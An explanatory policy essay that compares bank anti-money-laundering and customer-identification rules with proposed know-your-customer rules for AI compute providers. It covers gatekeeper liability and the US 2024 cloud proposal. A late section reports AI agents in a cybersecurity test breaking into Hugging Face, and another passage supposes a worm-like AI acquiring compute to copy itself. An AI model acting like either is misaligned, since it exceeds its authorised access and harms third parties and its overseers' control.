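# Bank Anti-Money-Laundering Due Diligence as a Model for Know-Your-Customer Rules on Computing Power

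## What banks must do, and why the same is proposed for computing power

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require financial firms to help detect and prevent the disguising of criminal money. In the United States, they rest on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a 1970 law that Congress has amended many times. Under it, a bank must establish who its customers are, identify the people behind corporate customers, monitor accounts, and report to the government any activity that looks unlawful. Know your customer (KYC) is the general name for checking who a customer is and what they are likely to do.

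Compute providers are firms that rent out computing power, which the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models need in large amounts. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, the policy researchers Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require these providers to run KYC checks on their biggest customers, modeled on the checks banks run. Microsoft had already called for something similar, and parts of the US government have since moved in the same direction.

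### How laundering works, and how the law caught up with it

Suppose a drug dealer has $200,000 in small notes and owns a car wash. The dealer pays the notes into the car wash's bank account a little at a time, as if they were customers' payments. The car wash then pays invoices from a consulting company that does no consulting, and that company wires the money to a second company abroad. A year later, the foreign company lends the dealer the money to buy a house. FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* calls these steps placement (getting the money into the financial system), layering (moving it around until the trail is confusing) and integration (bringing it back as apparently clean wealth). FinCEN is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US Treasury bureau that writes BSA rules and receives the reports. Each bank in this chain may notice nothing odd, because one handles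 a small firm's takings, another handles fees and a third handles a loan.

Congress began by requiring banks, under the 1970 Act, to report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, as FinCEN explains. Banks also had to identify the person making the transaction and keep records that investigators could use later. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, but Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and in customers' efforts to evade them.

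Customers could avoid the reporting requirement by depositing $9,000 at a time. In 1986 Congress outlawed this practice, called structuring, made money laundering a federal crime in its own right, and required banks to set up procedures for complying with the BSA. Egan and Heim date the structuring offence to 2001, but FinCEN places it in the 1986 law.

The Annunzio-Wylie Act of 1992 required banks to file suspicious activity reports (SARs), which are confidential reports to FinCEN about transactions a firm suspects are unlawful. Banks must file a cash report whenever the amount passes $10,000, but deciding whether to file a SAR requires judgement. For example, a car wash that deposits $9,500 every Friday, whatever the weather, gives a bank grounds to file one even though no deposit reaches the cash-report threshold. According to FinCEN's timeline, the change was made because investigators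 needed more information on suspicious transactions. The SAR form came into use in 1996 and replaced the criminal referral forms banks had been filing. In 1994 Congress also told the banking agencies to develop procedures for examining banks' AML work, and required money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, to register with the government.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 shifted the emphasis from the source of money to the identity of the customer, because money for terrorism may come from a legal source and be criminal only in its use. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 extended AML programs to all financial institutions and strengthened identification requirements. It led to the customer identification program (CIP), a firm's written procedure for collecting and verifying a new customer's identity. The Act also barred dealings with foreign shell banks, which have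 no physical presence in any country, and required closer checks on accounts for foreign banks and private-banking clients. It gave the Treasury power to impose "special measures" on a country, an institution or a type of transaction that it considers a primary laundering concern.

A bank in the car-wash scheme could therefore verify that the consulting company existed without learning that the dealer owned it. FinCEN's 2016 due diligence rule, which banks had to follow from May 2018, required them to identify the beneficial owners of their company customers, meaning the people who ultimately own or control a company, whatever name is on the papers. Customer due diligence (CDD) means identifying the customer and its beneficial owners, understanding what the account is for, and monitoring it afterwards.

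The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, required companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN, though FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025. The Act also required the Treasury to publish national priorities, so that banks could focus their effort where the risk is, and it expanded rewards for whistleblowers.

### Who does what

Banks do the daily work of gathering documents, monitoring customers and deciding what to report. They need only suspicion to file a report, not proof of a crime.

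FinCEN writes the rules, collects the reports and can fine a bank that fails in its duties. According to Egan and Heim, the 2024 federal budget funded 350 staff there, far too few to inspect the country's thousands of banks. Inspections are instead the job of the federal banking agencies, chiefly the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Their examiners inspect each bank and test whether its AML program works. They all follow the *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA)/Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Examination Manual*, which federal and state agencies wrote together through a joint council, the FFIEC. According to a joint fact sheet from the agencies and the Treasury, reported by the ABA Banking Journal, bank management corrects about 95 percent of the deficiencies found without any enforcement action or penalty.

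Law enforcement agencies, including the FBI and IRS criminal investigators, search the reports and build the cases. FinCEN also connects investigators from different agencies who are running similar searches. Freis, then the bureau's director, said in *Prepared Remarks* that it had done this more than 1,000 times in a single year.

The dealer's second company is abroad, where none of these agencies has authority. The system there depends on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the Group of Seven founded in 1989 to set international standards. Its 40 recommendations, which include KYC requirements, are not binding until a member country writes them into its own law. Much of their force comes from a public list of countries with poor safeguards, because the FATF calls on its members to apply stricter checks to customers from those countries. National offices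 like FinCEN share intelligence through a separate body, the Egmont Group, which had 166 member offices when Egan and Heim wrote.

Compute has no such chain of institutions. Egan and Heim propose building the American part of one in the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already administers export controls.

### How computing power is rented

AI models run on specialised chips, which data centres link into clusters of hundreds or many thousands. Few developers can afford to build a data centre like this, so most rent. Renting servers, storage and networking remotely is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A customer opens an account, chooses the type and number of chips and the rental period, and then uses the chips over the internet. A small order may require little more than a web form and a payment card, but a customer who wants thousands of chips usually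 negotiates a contract with the provider.

In 2023, Egan and Heim expected the burden of KYC to be light, partly because the best-resourced providers (Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) could absorb it. That picture was already a little narrow. Specialist firms such as CoreWeave also rent out AI chips, as do small operators and resellers in many countries, and few of those have a large compliance department.

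A customer can use the same rented machines to train a new model, run an existing one to answer users' questions (inference), simulate the weather, host a shop's website or launch a cyberattack on a power company. The provider sees less of this activity than a bank sees of a payment, for which the bank knows the sum, the sender and the recipient. The provider knows what it needs to fill the order and send the bill: which chips the customer is renting, how they are connected and for how many hours. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data.

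The billing records do reveal size, however. Egan and Heim point out that chip-hours convert into a total number of operations, the usual measure of how much computing went into a model:

total operations = chips × seconds × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in actual use

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is 21.6 million chip-hours, or at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the customer's software keeps the chips at 40 percent of their top speed, the actual total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵. The provider can calculate the maximum from the bill but has to estimate the percentage. That estimate is probably good enough for a reporting threshold, but it does not show whether the chips trained a model or only ran one, since both can take a lot of computation.

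### Three aims that need different information

People who want KYC for compute want it for different reasons, and a check that serves one may be useless for another.

One aim of know-your-customer rules on computing power is to stop firms from evading export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese firms could still log in to those chips elsewhere. Representative Josh Gottheimer, speaking for a bill on the subject in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), called this "renting what they can't buy". To prevent it, the provider needs to know who ultimately owns the customer. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo,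 including China. The control therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, and the subsidiary's ownership matters much more than what it plans to compute.

Chip licences already contain a KYC duty of this sort. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter that wants case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip or its equivalents must certify that the recipient will screen out unauthorised remote users. The exporter must also list the remote users that are located in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including Belarus and Venezuela.

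Egan and Heim wanted checks of this kind instead of a ban on Chinese cloud customers. They argued that a ban would reduce American firms' market share and push China towards its own chips. A cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer is using and cut off access at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. The argument is strongest when the provider is under American jurisdiction and knows the customer's identity, which KYC has to establish.

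Another aim is to make large training runs visible to government. Many of the customers are respectable American companies under no suspicion, so reporting on them is closer to a bank's $10,000 cash report than to a SAR. Officials need the quantity of compute, some sign that the customer is training a model, and the name of a person to call. Egan and Heim hoped that such reports would warn of sudden advances in capability and build up the government's own knowledge of AI. They suggested a threshold near the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which would have covered only a handful of models in 2023.

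A high computing-power threshold misses smaller specialised models, and Egan and Heim conceded that some of these already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. A customer's stated purpose is hard to verify without looking at the customer's data, so they proposed starting from the type of cluster, its networking and the chip-hours, which the provider already knows. A developer that trains in its own data centre has no provider to check on it, and Egan and Heim left open whether such companies should monitor themselves and keep their own records.

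The third aim, denying infrastructure to cyberattackers, came first in US policy. Foreign hackers rent American servers to attack American targets, and an attacker may need only one cheap machine, without an AI chip, for a few days. A size threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers would therefore exempt nearly every attacker too. The provider has to verify every customer's identity at sign-up, however small the account, and then act on signs of abuse. Ownership charts are little help against someone who poses as a private individual with a stolen card. In a footnote, Egan and Heim add a customer with no banking precedent, an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and acquires compute to copy itself. They propose ensuring that whoever gains access is a legitimate legal entity.

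In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule on customer identification by US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers (the 2024 cloud proposal). The proposal addressed both cyberattacks and AI training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) traces these aims to two presidential orders issued nearly three years apart.

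### US measures so far

A client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes American chip controls as expanding "in fits and starts". The dates of the controls support this description, and the cloud measures have been at least as irregular.

- January 2021: Executive Order 13984 directs the Commerce Department to propose KYC rules for cloud providers.
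- October 2022: BIS issues its first controls on advanced AI chips for China.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the chip controls, and Executive Order 14110 calls for records on foreign customers who train large models.
- January 2024: The Commerce Department publishes the 2024 cloud proposal.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips; President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
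- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case licensing of H200-class chips for China; the House passes the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, a count that comes from Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.
- June 2026: Two members of Congress introduce the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily.
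- November 2026: A BIS rule on overseas data centres that supply compute to firms from arms-embargoed countries (the 2026 remote-access rule) takes effect and removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

Recent US documents often use "super intelligence" (SI) where older ones use "AI". President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found some agencies still using the old term in December. The "SI chips" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) are the AI chips of earlier rules. According to the same press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council helped write the November rule, so FinCEN's parent department has already helped draft a rule on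 compute.

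## The case for making an intermediary enforce the law

When a bank closes the car-wash owner's account, it does work that a detective might otherwise have to do, and it bears the cost. The law has made the bank a gatekeeper, a private firm responsible for stopping or reporting its customers' wrongdoing. Legal scholars have debated since the 1980s when this arrangement makes sense, and their tests are general enough to apply to a firm that rents out chips.

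### What a gatekeeper duty is

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman 1986) uses the term "gatekeeper liability" for liability that falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Typical gatekeepers are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. They don't lead the wrongdoing or gain the most from it, but the wrongdoer needs something from them.

Under a licensing system, such as the one BIS runs for chip exports, officials examine a transaction and approve or reject it before it happens. Under a gatekeeper duty, the firm makes that decision, and officials see only the cases it reports and whatever they find when they inspect it. A government can combine the two approaches, as BIS does when it makes remote-user screening a condition of an H200 licence.

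Firms also screen customers and partners for their own reasons. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) gives the example of a bank that inspects a borrower's land for hazardous chemicals because the land secures the loan. A cloud company likewise protects itself when it rejects stolen payment cards. Van Loo also describes "encouraged" enforcement, in which the law gives a firm a reason to police others without ordering it to. For example, a drug company that is liable for its ingredient supplier's violations may audit the supplier even though no rule requires an audit. Reports under the Cloud Security Act are also voluntary.

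A gatekeeper duty also differs from liability for one's own wrong and from an employer's vicarious liability for its employees. Kraakman's *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998) defines vicarious liability as absolute liability for someone whose activities one directs, and a bank does not direct its depositors. AML law ordinarily punishes a bank for running a poor program or failing to report, and holds the launderer responsible for the laundering itself.

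The choice between strict liability and a duty to take reasonable steps affects how hard a firm looks for misconduct. Kraakman reports an argument by the law scholar Jennifer Arlen that strict liability can discourage monitoring, because a firm that investigates misconduct also produces evidence against itself. A duty to take reasonable steps avoids this problem, since a firm that looked properly and missed something is not liable. It is unusually easy for compute providers to avoid looking, because they can sell confidential computing. Strict liability for every crime committed on their machines would give them a reason to sell more of it.

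### Kraakman's conditions

Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out the four conditions under which Kraakman thought the law should compel gatekeeping:

- The misconduct is serious, and the penalties a state can realistically impose do not deter it.
- Private incentives to stop it are missing or too weak.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever other suppliers they can find.
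- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also weighed the harm to innocent third parties. Bank accounts and cloud computing are so widely used that keeping this harm tolerable should be a fifth condition.

A penalty deters a calculating offender only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain from the crime. If a laundering scheme is worth $200,000 and the police catch one offender in fifty, the fine has to exceed $10 million, which the offender cannot pay. Prison adds to the threat, but only for people the courts can reach. Foreign hackers and Chinese firms renting forbidden chips are mostly out of reach, so the case for a gatekeeper is strong in their case.

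The case for making an intermediary enforce the law is weaker when the customer is a large American AI developer, which has a known address and plenty of assets. The government could order the developer to report its own training runs. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to establish. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) offer the best reply for compute in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They point out that governments now depend on what AI companies report about themselves, and that those companies have growing reasons to obscure this information. A compute provider's records would give governments a second source.

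Banks and cloud companies have little incentive to investigate their customers for signs of wrongdoing unless the law requires it. A bank has reason to ask whether a borrower can repay, but a launderer's deposits are as useful to it as anyone else's. A cloud company has no commercial reason to ask who owns a Singapore customer that pays its invoices on time. Some of the largest providers also have partnerships with the AI developers they would have to police.

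The condition that wrongdoers cannot simply go elsewhere is harder to meet. Van Loo notes that a company whose auditor refuses to approve a fraudulent deal can try another auditor, unless the first must disclose what it found. Stock exchanges had a similar weakness. In the early 1900s the New York Stock Exchange handled only a fraction of the trades even in New York, because brokers also dealt in offices, coffee houses and the street. Federal law did not require every broker to register until 1983. A compute rule that bound only the five best-known American cloud companies would likewise let customers turn to small operators and resellers.

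Providers can calculate a customer's use from billing records they already keep, which helps limit the cost of compliance. Whether the law can get them to act on those records depends on enforcement. Banks largely ignored their duty to report cash transactions for thirteen years before the Bank of Boston was penalized.

Innocent customers could be harmed. The warning signs Egan and Heim suggest include a director or senior manager affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern, large flows of data to or from such a country, and unclear sources of funding. A start-up that exchanges data with a Beijing university where its chief scientist also holds a post would show two of these signs while doing nothing wrong. A report to the government might do it little harm, but a provider that refused its business as a precaution could ruin it.

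### Who depends on whom

An auditor's client pays the auditor and can replace it. Tuch lists this dependence among the recognised flaws of gatekeeping, along with gatekeepers' tendency to work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongdoing.

Van Loo describes a newer arrangement that reverses the dependence. US agencies have required some of the largest companies to police the businesses they deal with. BP audits the operators of offshore oil platforms, American Express monitors debt collectors, and Facebook checks how app developers handle users' data. The enforcing firm is usually a client of the businesses it polices, or at least a partner they cannot do without, so they may not survive if it stops dealing with them.

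A compute provider resembles an auditor in that it takes money from the firm it is supposed to watch, and Facebook in that it controls access to something the other firm needs. Its leverage probably depends on the customer's size. A start-up with a few hundred chips can do little if its provider cuts it off, whereas a developer renting a whole data centre may account for much of the provider's revenue. A provider would therefore find it hardest to be strict about the largest training runs, which are the ones that most interest governments.

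Van Loo considers the model too new and too little studied to endorse, and warns that badly designed versions create a lot of unaccountable authority. A company can drop a customer without publishing a draft or taking comments, which an agency usually has to do when it makes a rule.

Asking less of gatekeepers can reduce the effect of their dependence on clients. Tuch examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, modelled on AML reporting, under which lawyers, underwriters and accountants would report mere suspicions to a regulator and gain immunity in return. The low threshold makes it harder for them to ignore signs of wrongdoing, and early reporting leaves less time for loyalty to the client to build up. But if the immunity is broad, an underwriter can file a report and stop checking. If it is narrow, reporting only adds to the underwriter's existing duties, and the report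 may even count as proof that the underwriter had seen warning signs. Tuch still supports the proposal. Drafters of a reporting duty for compute will have to decide whether a provider may keep serving a customer it has reported, and who is responsible if harm follows.

### The proposal for compute

The scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 sets a threshold for the total number of operations a customer runs. A provider counts each customer's operations and begins its checks before the customer reaches the threshold. It collects incorporation papers, the names of directors and beneficial owners, and a general statement of purpose, and verifies what it can against government registries. It then watches for use that does not fit the stated purpose, reports customers who match the government's "high-risk" profile, and keeps records of refusals as well as sales. Egan and Heim also suggested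 that foreign organisations on the Entity List, a BIS list of restricted parties, should need a licence for compute above the threshold.

Several premises hold this up, and one can accept some without the others.

Egan and Heim assume that the models most likely to be dangerous come from the largest training runs, and that the burden will be light because few customers train at that scale. Both assumptions weaken over time, and adjusting the threshold to restore one weakens the other further. They expected the compute used in training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, after three years the largest runs would be 8 to 64 times the original threshold, and many more developers would have crossed it. Regulators could raise the threshold to exempt them. But better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If the requirement halves every year,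 a model that once took 10²⁶ operations takes 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later, and regulators would have to lower the threshold to cover it. Egan and Heim acknowledged both pressures and proposed regular reviews.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting the threshold in those reviews whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. This would keep the threshold tied to capability, but each adjustment would cover more customers.

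The case also assumes that developers rent their compute, mostly from American firms. Heim and colleagues concede that the most advanced research happens at the giant cloud companies or in close partnership with them. They would apply the rules to a company's internal use too, so that a developer could not avoid them by not counting itself as a customer. That closes the gap formally, but a company that checks itself is no longer an intermediary and needs an ordinary regulator.

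Customers have already assembled ownership information for their banks, and Egan and Heim also argue that this will make it easy to get. But a shell company that satisfied a bank can give the same documents to a cloud provider.

The last premise is that other countries will adopt similar rules. If they do not, customers can move to places with looser rules, and Heim and colleagues say the scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it. Al Ramiah and colleagues go much further, proposing a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that could halt any training run above a set size. In their design, KYC is one tool among several. A global registry would track chips from the factory onwards, limits built into the hardware would cap what a cluster can do, and export controls and production quotas would restrict supply. The registry would help with developers that buy chips instead of renting them,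 since cloud providers never deal with them. But this plan is a much larger undertaking. Some of the hardware does not exist in usable form, and Al Ramiah and colleagues do not take the technology or the political will for granted.

### Four jobs for a provider

Zittrain describes three roles that Kraakman distinguished for intermediaries. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone knows the client well enough to influence its conduct. A bank partly fills all three roles when it files suspicious activity reports, refuses accounts and monitors the customers it keeps. Heim and colleagues divide a compute provider's work differently, into security, record keeping, verification and enforcement.

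As a securer, the provider protects models and data from thieves, which has little to do with policing customers. The law should require this protection even though customers already want it, because a stolen model can harm people outside the contract, so the customer may pay for less protection than the public needs.

Record keeping links compute use to real people and companies, which helps investigators after an incident. It does not directly prevent incidents, but customers who know the records exist may behave better.

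Verification means confirming who the customer is, how much compute it has used and, within limits, what kind of work it is doing. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably distinguish large-scale training from other uses without reading the customer's code, but could not confirm which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a required safety test. Enforcing a rule about training data or safety tests would require either access to the customer's secrets or techniques still in development.

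Enforcement, in which the provider restricts or cuts off access, has the greatest effect and carries the greatest risk of injustice. The provider would be acting on incomplete information, often against a paying customer, and could mistakenly shut down a hospital's software. This is a reason to let providers suspend service on their own judgement only in urgent cases, and to have them wait for an official order otherwise.

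### Money that stays put and models that do not

Suppose the car-wash scheme succeeds and the police discover it two years later. Prosecutors can still freeze the dealer's remaining accounts and seize the house, so late reports are worth filing.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and downloads in about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection. A provider can shut off cloud access at any time, which Egan and Heim see as an advantage, but this only stops further use of the chips. If the customer has already copied the model, closing the account and wiping the provider's machines doesn't affect the copy.

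A compute provider can have more time to intervene than a bank. A wire transfer may take seconds, while a large training run takes weeks or months, during which the provider can question the customer and stop the run. The customer may still have saved partly trained versions and could resume elsewhere. Serving a finished model to millions of users also takes many chips, so a provider that refuses service after training can limit how widely the customer deploys the model, though someone who wants it for a single attack may need very few chips.

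Compute rules therefore have to rely more than bank rules do on checks made before and during a computing job. This puts innocent customers at greater risk of being wrongly blocked, because a provider that acts early has less evidence.

### When the customer is known and the agents are not under control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Identity checks would not have helped stop them.

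Any provider whose machines the agents used was dealing with OpenAI, and OpenAI's incorporation papers, directors and owners would have passed every check on Egan and Heim's list. For self-spreading AI systems, Egan and Heim propose making sure that whoever obtains compute is a legitimate legal entity. That does not cover this case either, because the agents were working under a legitimate entity's name.

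Banks face a similar problem when a respectable company's bookkeeper starts paying invoices to himself. The company passes the identity check, so the bank has to notice that the payments are unusual. A compute provider would find it harder to spot misuse during a cybersecurity test, because the customer has said to expect traffic that looks like an attack. The provider could still help once the victim complained, since it would know whom to call at the customer and could suspend the machines. Heim and colleagues' examples of enforcement include disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm.

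The intrusion also fits poorly with Kraakman's condition that ordinary penalties fail to deter. American courts have jurisdiction over OpenAI, so the government can pursue it directly.

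## Customer identification in banks and in the US cloud proposal

A bank needs to know who holds an account before it can usefully monitor the account or report on it. The customer identification program (CIP) rule governs how banks identify customers. *Customer identification program requirements for banks* contains the rule's current text and is part of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal reused much of that text, sometimes word for word, but its changes would have required cloud providers to do a rather different kind of check.

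### Opening a bank account

Each bank writes its own customer identification program (CIP), suited to its size and type of business. The bank's procedures must let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. This standard allows for some mistakes, and the bank has to verify identities only as far as is reasonable and practicable.

A customer is, roughly, a person who opens a new account. Someone who opens an account for a child, or for a club that is not a legal person, counts as the customer. According to *"Customer Identification Program" or CIP*, by the compliance publisher Wolters Kluwer, the definition excludes most financial institutions, government agencies and companies listed on major stock exchanges. It also excludes people who already have an account, if the bank reasonably believes it knows who they are, so they can open another account there without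 a new identity check.

Before opening the account, the bank must obtain four items:

- The customer's name.
- The date of birth, if the customer is an individual.
- An address, which for a company means a principal place of business or another physical location.
- An identification number. Americans give a taxpayer number. Foreigners can give a taxpayer number, a passport number, an alien identification card number, or the number of another government document that shows nationality or residence and carries a photograph or similar safeguard.

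The bank then verifies the customer's identity, but it may do this within a reasonable time after the account opens. Money can therefore move before the bank finishes checking.

A bank can verify a customer's identity with documents, such as an unexpired passport or driving licence. It can also contact the customer, compare the information they provided with a credit bureau's file or a public database, ask another bank for a reference, or obtain a financial statement. If the bank opens accounts online, its procedures must cover customers who never appear in person.

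Certified articles of incorporation may be enough to verify a company's identity. The CIP rule requires the bank to look at the people with authority over the account, including signatories, only if it cannot verify the company by the usual methods.

The bank must decide in advance when failed verification means refusing an account, what use to allow while checks continue, when to close the account, and when to file a SAR. It must also compare customers with government lists of known or suspected terrorists. This check covers only lists the Treasury has designated for the purpose, so it is narrower than the sanctions screening banks do under other rules.

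Banks keep a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes, and descriptions of the documents and checks for five years after the record is made. A bank may rely on another financial institution's check of a shared customer only if the reliance is reasonable, the other institution has a federal regulator and its own AML duty, and it certifies every year, under contract, that it is doing the checks. Examiners test compliance with these rules using FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), a section of their manual.

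### A verified customer can still be dangerous

Identification means collecting a person's details, and verification means checking that the details are real and belong to the person giving them. Neither shows what the person is likely to do with the account.

Verifying a customer's identity is separate from judging the customer's risk. A convicted launderer just out of prison may apply under his own name with a valid passport, so the bank can easily verify him but has good reason to watch the account. A widow whose only photo ID has expired may be hard to verify and pose almost no risk. Banks judge risk under a neighbouring section of the regulations, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification programs for banks, savings associations, credit unions* (2018), which requires them to understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship, use that understanding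 to build a risk profile, and monitor the account.

The two judgements overlap in the customer identification program (CIP), although the risk considered there is mostly that of getting a customer's identity wrong. A bank must base its verification procedures on the risks of its account types, its methods of opening accounts and its customer base, so an online-only bank should check identities more carefully than a village branch where the staff know everyone.

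### Three difficult applicants

Suppose a thief applies online with a nurse's real name, birth date, address and Social Security number. A credit bureau confirms all of these details because they are true. This proves that the nurse exists, but not that she is the one applying. The bank would do better to call her on a number it found independently, or to compare the applicant's face with a photo document. The rule permits both methods but doesn't require either.

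A synthetic identity is harder to catch because it belongs to no real person. The fraudster typically combines a real Social Security number, perhaps a child's, with an invented name and birth date. Even if an early application for credit fails, it may lead a credit bureau to open a file in the invented name. A bank that later compares an application with that file finds a match. Checking the number against Social Security Administration records could expose the mismatch, but the rule lets the bank choose which source to use.

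The bank rules make allowances for lawful customers who lack papers. A bank must have a procedure for people who cannot show an unexpired photo document. A homeless man can give the street address of a relative or another contact, and someone who has applied for a taxpayer number can open an account before it arrives. The requirement for an identification number is much less flexible. A refugee who has no passport, taxpayer number or other qualifying government document cannot meet it, even if a charity has known her for years and will vouch for her.

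### How often false identities pass

The CIP rule does not require banks to measure how many false identities they accept, and the number would be hard to calculate from the records kept under the rule. A bank can count the applicants it rejected, but it discovers a false identity it accepted only if something later exposes it, such as a victim's complaint or an unpaid loan. A launderer who pays his bills and steals from nobody at the bank may never appear in its fraud figures.

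Even a good pass rate could mislead, because applicants can try again. Take an imaginary check that stops 90 percent of false applications. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 65 percent after ten attempts and about 90 percent after twenty-two. A hacker who needs one server for one weekend can afford twenty-two attempts, unless the provider recognises that they come from the same person or each new identity costs a lot.

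The same check can also reject honest customers. If 1,000 of a million sign-ups are false, it stops 900 of them. If it also wrongly rejects 1 percent of honest applicants, it turns away 9,990 people, or about eleven for every false applicant it stops. A stricter check might catch more attackers, but it would probably reject more honest customers too.

### The cloud proposal beside the bank rule

The Commerce Department published its cloud proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), because foreign hackers move from one rented American server to the next before investigators can identify them. The department wanted providers to keep records that investigators could request.

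| Element | Bank CIP rule | 2024 cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Anyone opening a new account, with some exclusions | Foreign customers, and accounts with a foreign beneficial owner |
| Data collected | Name, date of birth, address, identification number | Name, address, payment details, email, telephone, internet (IP) addresses, and the beneficial owners of an entity |
| Standard | Reasonable belief about true identity | The same |
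| Methods | Documents, other methods, or both | The same |
| Timing of verification | Within a reasonable time after opening | Before opening, though a program may set terms for use while checks continue |
| Failed verification | Refuse, restrict or close; decide whether to file a SAR | Refuse, restrict, monitor or close; offer redress |
| List check | Terrorist lists designated by the Treasury | None in the CIP |
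| Record retention | Five years | Two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it |
| Oversight | Bank examiners | Annual certification to Commerce, plus risk-based assessments |
| Exemption | Regulator may exempt a bank or account type, with the Treasury's agreement | Commerce may exempt a provider that has an abuse-deterrence program |
| Cutting off customers | Separate Treasury powers | Commerce may restrict or ban accounts for foreign persons or for people in a country |

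Commerce copied the core of the bank rule, including the extra check on a company's signatories when ordinary verification fails. Its biggest change to the data was to drop the birth date and the government identification number. Commerce had concluded from earlier comments that verifying national identification numbers was unnecessary and would be unduly burdensome. Leaving out the number spares customers from giving a passport number to a web host, but it also removes the detail that best distinguishes people with the same name.

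The US proposal would require cloud providers to log the IP addresses from which a foreign customer used or managed an account, with dates and times. The CIP rule for banks does not require this. The addresses are useful because two accounts under different names that share an address may belong to one attacker. But a careful attacker will use a rented proxy, so the log will contain the proxy's address instead.

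The cloud proposal would also treat lawful customers without papers differently than the bank rule does. A refugee who cannot open a bank account for lack of an identification number would not need one for a cloud account. A homeless customer might be worse off, because the proposal's only stated alternative to a street address is a military post office box. Unlike the bank rule, the proposal includes a plan for redress when legitimate customers fail verification or someone has opened an account with their stolen details.

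Commerce's definition of IaaS covers a very wide range of products, including free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. A student in Nairobi who wanted to try a small server would first have to give all the listed details and pass verification. Commerce found that providers had no uniform practice before the proposal, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

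### Telling foreigners from Americans

A customer's nationality mostly affects which identification number they give a bank, but under the cloud proposal it determines whether the rule applies to their account.

The definition of a US person includes citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone located in the United States. A Brazilian tourist who rents a server while staying in Miami is therefore a US person, and so is an American citizen who rents one from Berlin. A Delaware company is also a US person, but the rule applies to its account if a German living in Munich owns at least 25 percent of the company or exercises substantial control over it, because the account then has a foreign beneficial owner.

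A provider cannot settle these questions with a web form. An IP address may show where a connection enters the network, but it is weak evidence of citizenship, and a payment card may come from a bank in a country where the holder no longer lives. The proposal would require reasonable due diligence on anyone who claims to be American, so a provider could not rely on a ticked box and would have to check American customers to establish that they are exempt.

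Commerce was inconsistent about which customers must provide the minimum data. In its explanation of the proposal, providers collect this data from all prospective customers and verify only the foreign ones. In the draft regulation, the minimum list applies to foreign customers and foreign owners, but providers must still collect enough information from everyone to establish who is American. Commerce also asked the public whether the proposed data would allow providers to distinguish American from foreign customers accurately.

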